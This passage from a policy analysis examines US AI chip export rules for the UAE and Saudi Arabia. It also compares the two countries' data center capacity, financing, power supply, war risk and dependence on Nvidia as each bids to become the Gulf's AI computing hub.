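So a Gulf buyer refused by the US would probably have ended up with fewer chips, and later, rather than the same number from Huawei. China could still win smaller contracts for cloud services, and Feakin expects it to offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A large Huawei order from a Gulf customer, delivered on time, would be good evidence for the supporters' case. Such an order is more likely from Saudi Arabia, where Humain's plans far exceed its published allowance, although its chief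 executive has ruled out buying from Huawei. Washington has already granted the UAE most of the access that a Chinese offer would compete with.

### Offshoring or extra capacity

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find, so each chip sold to a Gulf company would mean one fewer for an American company. McGuire thinks the July 2026 rule worsens an "already severe chip shortage" and slows American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Soliman, by contrast, sees the Gulf sites as an addition. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has promised that everything the company builds in the UAE "will be matched exactly in the United States", according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*.

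Whether supplying the Gulf reduces American computing capacity depends on whether chips or power are scarce. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data center does not get, and Emirati money for a matching site in Texas does not help much, because that site needs chips too. If Nvidia has chips to spare and American sites are waiting for power, the Gulf adds capacity that would not otherwise exist. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that slow permitting causes much of the US power shortage, and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway also have energy and are closer allies.

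They also predicted a race to the bottom, in which cheap Gulf energy and capital would draw every AI developer abroad. That incentive may be weaker now. Just Security cites a model in which a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. Under fairly conservative assumptions about wartime delay, shipping and insurance, the model's returns are lower in the UAE than in the United States.

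The 35,000 chips for each company had little effect on American buyers. Sales to the UAE could affect them much more, because the cap is gone and the campus could eventually hold millions of chips. If the split reported in 2025 holds, most of those chips would belong to American companies, which would still control the computing even though it was abroad. Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller, but Humain itself would control more of the chips. Delivery times for American customers would show whether Gulf orders are displacing theirs, and a public list of the American data centers funded by Emirati money would make it possible to check Xiao's promise.

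### What Washington got

Just Security's July 2026 critique says the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for its upgrade, and offered "no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia". The main gain it identifies is a reported Emirati promise that G42 will become mostly owned by American investors, which would bring it under closer US oversight. The Commerce Department's public reasons for the upgrade were mostly military, including Emirati support in the war with Iran. If that was the bargain, Washington exchanged chips for help with defense, and outsiders have no good way to judge how much that help is worth.

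Washington had used its leverage earlier, reportedly approving the 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" after a joint meeting in March 2026. Washington gave up much of this leverage in the July rule, although G42 still has to become a US company by April 2027 or apply again to keep its exemption.

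The administration says the UAE has earned its trust. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that officials had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" over its connections to China, according to a news report on MEXC. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called commentary about the July rule "inaccurate" and said the upgrade to the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

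Both countries' dealings with China give reasons to want more than assurances. According to Lawfare, when G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, control passed to a new investment vehicle that was also under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found it "revealing" that China did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei. Humain has pledged to divest from China, but the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. Soliman, who favors the sales, also wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements, mainly so that companies can plan. Publishing them would also let outsiders check compliance. Washington has more leverage left over Saudi Arabia than over the UAE, but the public knows less about how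 Washington is using it.

The dispute over MGX, the Emirati investment firm, is about whether some of the benefits went to the president's family. MGX invested in Binance using USD1, a stablecoin, or token designed to hold a fixed value, in this case one dollar. USD1 is issued by the Trump-affiliated company World Liberty Financial. A stablecoin issuer typically takes a dollar for each such token and keeps the interest on the reserves. At 4% interest, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

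Senator Warren calls the July rule "corrupt", and her accusations go beyond the stablecoin. She says the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty and that Trump made $263 million in connection with that deal, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. Aryam Investment, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, bought the stake before the Commerce Department approved G42's chips in November 2025. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars.

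The order of events is consistent with influence, but the war and the UAE's importance to American AI companies could also explain the rule. The rule's text contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings affected the decision. The sentence promising favorable review for MGX is harder to explain by the war, but officials could have had commercial reasons for it, since MGX also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department appears not to have answered the conflict-of-interest charge directly. Records of who proposed the MGX sentence, and why, would be more informative than either side's statements. According to Paktechstan, the site that carried Faisal's reports, the Senate has voted to subpoena Howard Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China, so senators may get to ask him about the sentence.

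## Which country is becoming the Gulf's AI computing hub

By December 2026 the UAE had much easier access to American chips than Saudi Arabia did. A computing hub also needs buildings, electricity and paying customers, and people who follow the region disagree about which country will have them.

Those who expect the UAE to stay ahead point to its head start. Robert Mogielnicki called the UAE the region's "technological frontrunner" in *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an October 2025 analysis for AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. He thought the Saudi strategy was more modest and more focused on domestic uses, though he saw signs of "grander Saudi plans" at Humain. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao of G42 wants the UAE to export intelligence rather than energy.

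Humain is the main proponent of the view that Saudi Arabia can catch up by using its land, energy and state capital. In September 2026 it was planning more than six gigawatts of data center capacity and said it was on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Just Security's contributors doubt that advanced data centers in the Gulf, Saudi or Emirati, will make economic sense while the war continues, and they have seen signs of weakening demand there for the best chips.

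### From announcement to operation

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have about the same data center capacity in operation, and most of the large numbers in this contest describe plans. The UAE has 475.8 megawatts in 26 data centers, or 45% of the total for the six Gulf monarchies, according to an industry association report covered in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Saudi communications ministry figure cited in IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a paid newswire article. The nine-megawatt gap means little because the counts come from different bodies and different months. Both counts also include ordinary data centers for banks, phone companies and websites, so neither measures AI computing.

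Saudi Arabia is slightly ahead of the UAE in construction and also leads in planned capacity, since Humain plans 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, more than the Abu Dhabi campus. The table converts each AI project's power capacity to a number of chips at two kilowatts per chip.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Running, all data centers | 476 MW | 467 MW |
| Under construction, all data centers | 417 MW | 486 MW |
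| AI capacity with at least some money behind it | First phase of Stargate UAE: 200 MW (100,000 chips) | State lending program: 250 MW (125,000 chips) |
| Announced AI capacity | 5 GW (2.5 million chips) | 6.6 GW (3.3 million chips) |

To meet their targets, both countries would have to build much faster than they ever have. Saudi Arabia's data center capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 440 at the end of 2025, an average of 93 a year. Reaching the national target of 1.5 gigawatts by 2030 would require adding more than 200 megawatts a year. Humain's target for 2030 is 3 gigawatts, twice the national target, so at least one of them is not a realistic forecast.

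Al Bayan reports that the plan in the UAE is to add 250 megawatts every quarter after Stargate's first phase. Each quarterly addition would equal more than half of the data-centre capacity the country now runs.

### Is Stargate UAE running?

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts were operating. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the expected start date. A promotional page, UAE Preferred's *stargate uae on track for 2026 launch*, later narrowed this to the third quarter. By June, the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In mid-November, the industry association still thought a fourth-quarter start was likely.

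The best independent tracking is *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, updated on November 23. It lists current power as zero and projects that the first two buildings will start operating in December. But Epoch's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete, so the zero comes from its timeline rather than a recent view of the site. Epoch based the December estimate on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule. A recent image showing the cooling equipment running would be much better evidence.

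Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user of the chips and G42 as their likely owner. OpenAI is therefore a committed customer, though it won't use the chips until the buildings open. Some of the computing may be used within the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished one-gigawatt cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. Abu Dhabi's government signed up for OpenAI services in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

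The rest of the gigawatt is further off. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of work on more buildings in its November 2025 image, and its median estimate for completion of the full cluster is January 2028. If the first phase opens this month, the official schedule of adding 250 megawatts each quarter would reach a gigawatt at almost the same time, so the plan is ambitious but not unreasonable.

### What Humain has running, and what it has announced

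Humain already has AI hardware running, but far less than it has announced. According to Just Security, it received some Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using them. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by August 31, 2026, systems with AMD's MI355X chips were live in the kingdom and serving customers there "and beyond". The announcement came eight months after the date Middle East AI News had given for the first 50 megawatts of the AMD project. Humain may therefore have been selling AI computing before Stargate UAE opened, though Microsoft and Core42 were already running AI chips elsewhere in the UAE.

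The biggest Saudi promises date from the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would develop with Humain. At two kilowatts per chip, the 600,000 chips would need 1.2 gigawatts, and the xAI site would hold 250,000 chips. The two plans probably overlap, because the xAI site would also use Nvidia chips.

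The next Nvidia deal was much smaller. In October 2026 Humain announced about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the fourth quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). That is 4.5% of 600,000 chips. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

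The October numbers also provide a check on the table's conversion from power to chips. Dividing 84 megawatts by 27,000 GPUs gives 3.1 kilowatts each, about 50% more than the two kilowatts used in the table, perhaps because Humain is allowing for newer chips or spare capacity. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need almost 1.9 gigawatts, which matches Humain's earlier goal for 2030, from November 2025. The correct chip counts for both countries may be about a third lower than the table shows.

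*Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August that AWS's own Saudi project was ready to launch by the end of the year. The project appears to be the ordinary cloud region that Amazon was building before it signed with Humain. It would make the kingdom more useful to businesses, but it offers little evidence about large AI clusters.

### Customers and electricity

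The UAE has the stronger customers. OpenAI is taking the first phase of Stargate, and G42's Khazna has already allocated all of the 360 megawatts it is building, Al Bayan reports. OpenAI also has reasons to stay. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, describes agreements with Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors and energy companies, and says that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If Abu Dhabi's funds invested, they would gain some influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI would then be paying for computing in the UAE partly with Abu Dhabi's money.

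Humain's equivalent of OpenAI would be xAI, whose 500 megawatts would exceed OpenAI's first phase if they materialize. For now, the 50 megawatts for the unnamed American company look like the firmer commitment because that deal has a start date.

The Saudi case is strongest on electricity. Running the Abu Dhabi campus's five gigawatts all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the 173 that the UAE used in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same fraction. Humain's 6.6 gigawatts would take 58 terawatt-hours, or 18% of what the Saudi grid delivers in a year. Cooling raises both shares. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), another paid newswire piece, adds 18% for cooling and puts the Abu Dhabi campus's share at 30%. It also cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that all UAE data centers will use just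 over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. One gigawatt at Stargate would need more than that if it ran at 70% of capacity.

Although Saudi Arabia has enough electricity, a new data center there needs a feasibility study, an agreed connection point and usually a bigger substation before it can use it. Tenders for a large supply point and two substations that Humain's sites need went out in the first half of 2026. IT Business Net puts the wait for transformers at two to four years, so some of the equipment would arrive between 2028 and 2030, too late for much of the 3-gigawatt target. Abu Dhabi has to build new generating capacity for its later phases, but its first 200 megawatts are further along.

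Cheap power matters less than Gulf promoters suggest. Data centers in Abu Dhabi pay about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the first phase of Stargate would use at most 2.1 terawatt-hours a year with cooling, which would cost roughly $145 million. Epoch AI estimates the phase's capital cost at $7.6 billion, or about $1.5 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Even free electricity would reduce the combined yearly cost of capital and power by less than a tenth, while leaving the chips idle for six months waiting for a connection would waste about $750 million.

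### Who pays

Humain is raising money from several sources. The state oil company Aramco has acquired 49% of it, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%, in a deal that brings 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) for future investment. On November 9, 2026, Humain signed loans worth $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, to buy GPUs and build substations and grid connections. These are the first loans under a program, announced in January, that could provide up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts of capacity, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In September, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

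If these sums are all separate, they total about $5.8 billion. Epoch's estimate for Stargate implies a cost of $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that rate, $5.8 billion would pay for roughly 150 megawatts, or 5% of the 3 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030, and the full 3 gigawatts would cost $114 billion. Humain can borrow more, its majority owner is very rich, and tenants such as xAI may buy their own chips. But the money identified so far is consistent with Humain building at the scale of the October deal.

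A stock market listing could help Humain. The company has been preparing for one but has announced neither a date nor a size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A listing would also require it to publish accounts, which would make its capacity claims much easier to check.

The UAE has not published a full financing plan for its campus either. Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion, and Epoch at $38 billion. The UAE has also promised to build matching capacity in the United States, which could roughly double the total cost, and G42 has been looking for outside investors too. Both governments can probably fund their first few hundred megawatts, but several gigawatts would be a large commitment even for Abu Dhabi or the Public Investment Fund, and would probably depend on American tenants signing long leases.

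### The war with Iran

The UAE has suffered more damage than Saudi Arabia. Iranian attacks in March 2026 hit two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Neither Reuters nor Just Security reported damage to a data center in Saudi Arabia.

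Stargate UAE is an obvious target. Iran's armed forces threatened the site in an April video that showed a map of it. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

Emirati officials have been rethinking the campus as a result. Four of Reuters' sources said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Work on the first phase is expected to continue with some added protection, and G42 told Reuters that the project was progressing as planned.

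Spreading the sites out would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own power connection and defenses. It would also weaken the case for the campus as a single giant cluster, since training a large model is harder across distant sites than in one place. Distance would be much less of a problem for running finished models for customers.

Documented delays are shorter than the damage might suggest. Stargate's first phase is about three months behind schedule, and its builders have not said whether the war caused the delay. The industry association blamed geopolitical disruption for the few additions to Gulf capacity in 2026 but gave no breakdown by country. Just Security's estimate of returns in the UAE assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. For a $38 billion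 cluster, that insurance would cost $190 million a year, more than the electricity bill for the first phase.

Saudi Arabia's size gives it an advantage because it can build farther from Iran. Its Red Sea coast is more than 1,000 kilometers away, whereas every site in the UAE is close to the Gulf. That coast is still within missile range, though, and foreign insurers and engineers may not distinguish much between two countries in the same war. The UAE is also more exposed if foreign staff leave, according to analysis in Just Security, because only about 15% of its AI specialists trained in the country, compared with over half of Saudi Arabia's.

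### Dependence on Nvidia

Both countries have built their plans around Nvidia. In November 2026, news came that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would step down after revelations about his private life that raised security questions. Huang had courted Gulf leaders personally. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive, but would lose some momentum without Huang as "the main driver". Sam Winter-Levy expects Nvidia to honor its contracts, check more carefully who uses its chips, and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

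If Winter-Levy is right, Saudi Arabia has more to lose, because most of Humain's 600,000 chips still depend on future orders and licenses. The October deal may already be a test of this, since its 27,000 GPUs would raise the total from 18,000 to 45,000, above the published allowance of 35,000. The deal might still be permitted if BIS counts two-GPU modules instead of individual GPUs, has approved more since, or has given the American customer its own license. The UAE is exposed mainly through G42, whose exemption the US government could decline to renew in April 2027 if it becomes more cautious.

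Humain is less dependent on Nvidia than Stargate UAE is, because its AMD systems are already serving customers and it has a partnership with Qualcomm. This protects Humain if Nvidia runs short of chips or changes strategy, but not if Washington refuses export licenses, which AMD's chips also need.

### Rivals with the same partners

The two countries compete for chips, engineers and tenants, but AWS, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco work in both. The attacks on Amazon's sites showed why a cloud company would want data centers in more than one Gulf country. A Saudi region could take over some work when Emirati servers fail, if customers' data rules allow it. Stargate UAE offers one very large block of computing to an American AI company, while Humain sells Arabic models and AI services as well as computing power. The projects overlap most in large leases to American developers, and xAI's Saudi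 project would compete directly with space on the Abu Dhabi campus. BIS would let xAI import chips into the UAE without a license, so choosing Saudi Arabia would indicate that land, power or Humain's money mattered more to xAI than avoiding the license paperwork.

On the evidence up to early December 2026, the UAE is modestly ahead in large-scale AI computing because it has the biggest cluster near completion, a committed tenant and easier access to chips. Its lead over Saudi Arabia amounts to about one project. A second American tenant at Stargate UAE and visible work on more than two buildings would widen that lead, particularly if BIS also renewed G42's exemption. Signs of Saudi progress would include construction at the xAI site, a license for well over 35,000 chips, and substations delivering power to Humain in time for its planned mid-2027 deployments. If neither country has more than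 a few hundred megawatts of AI chips running by the end of 2027, skeptics of both countries' plans will have been right.
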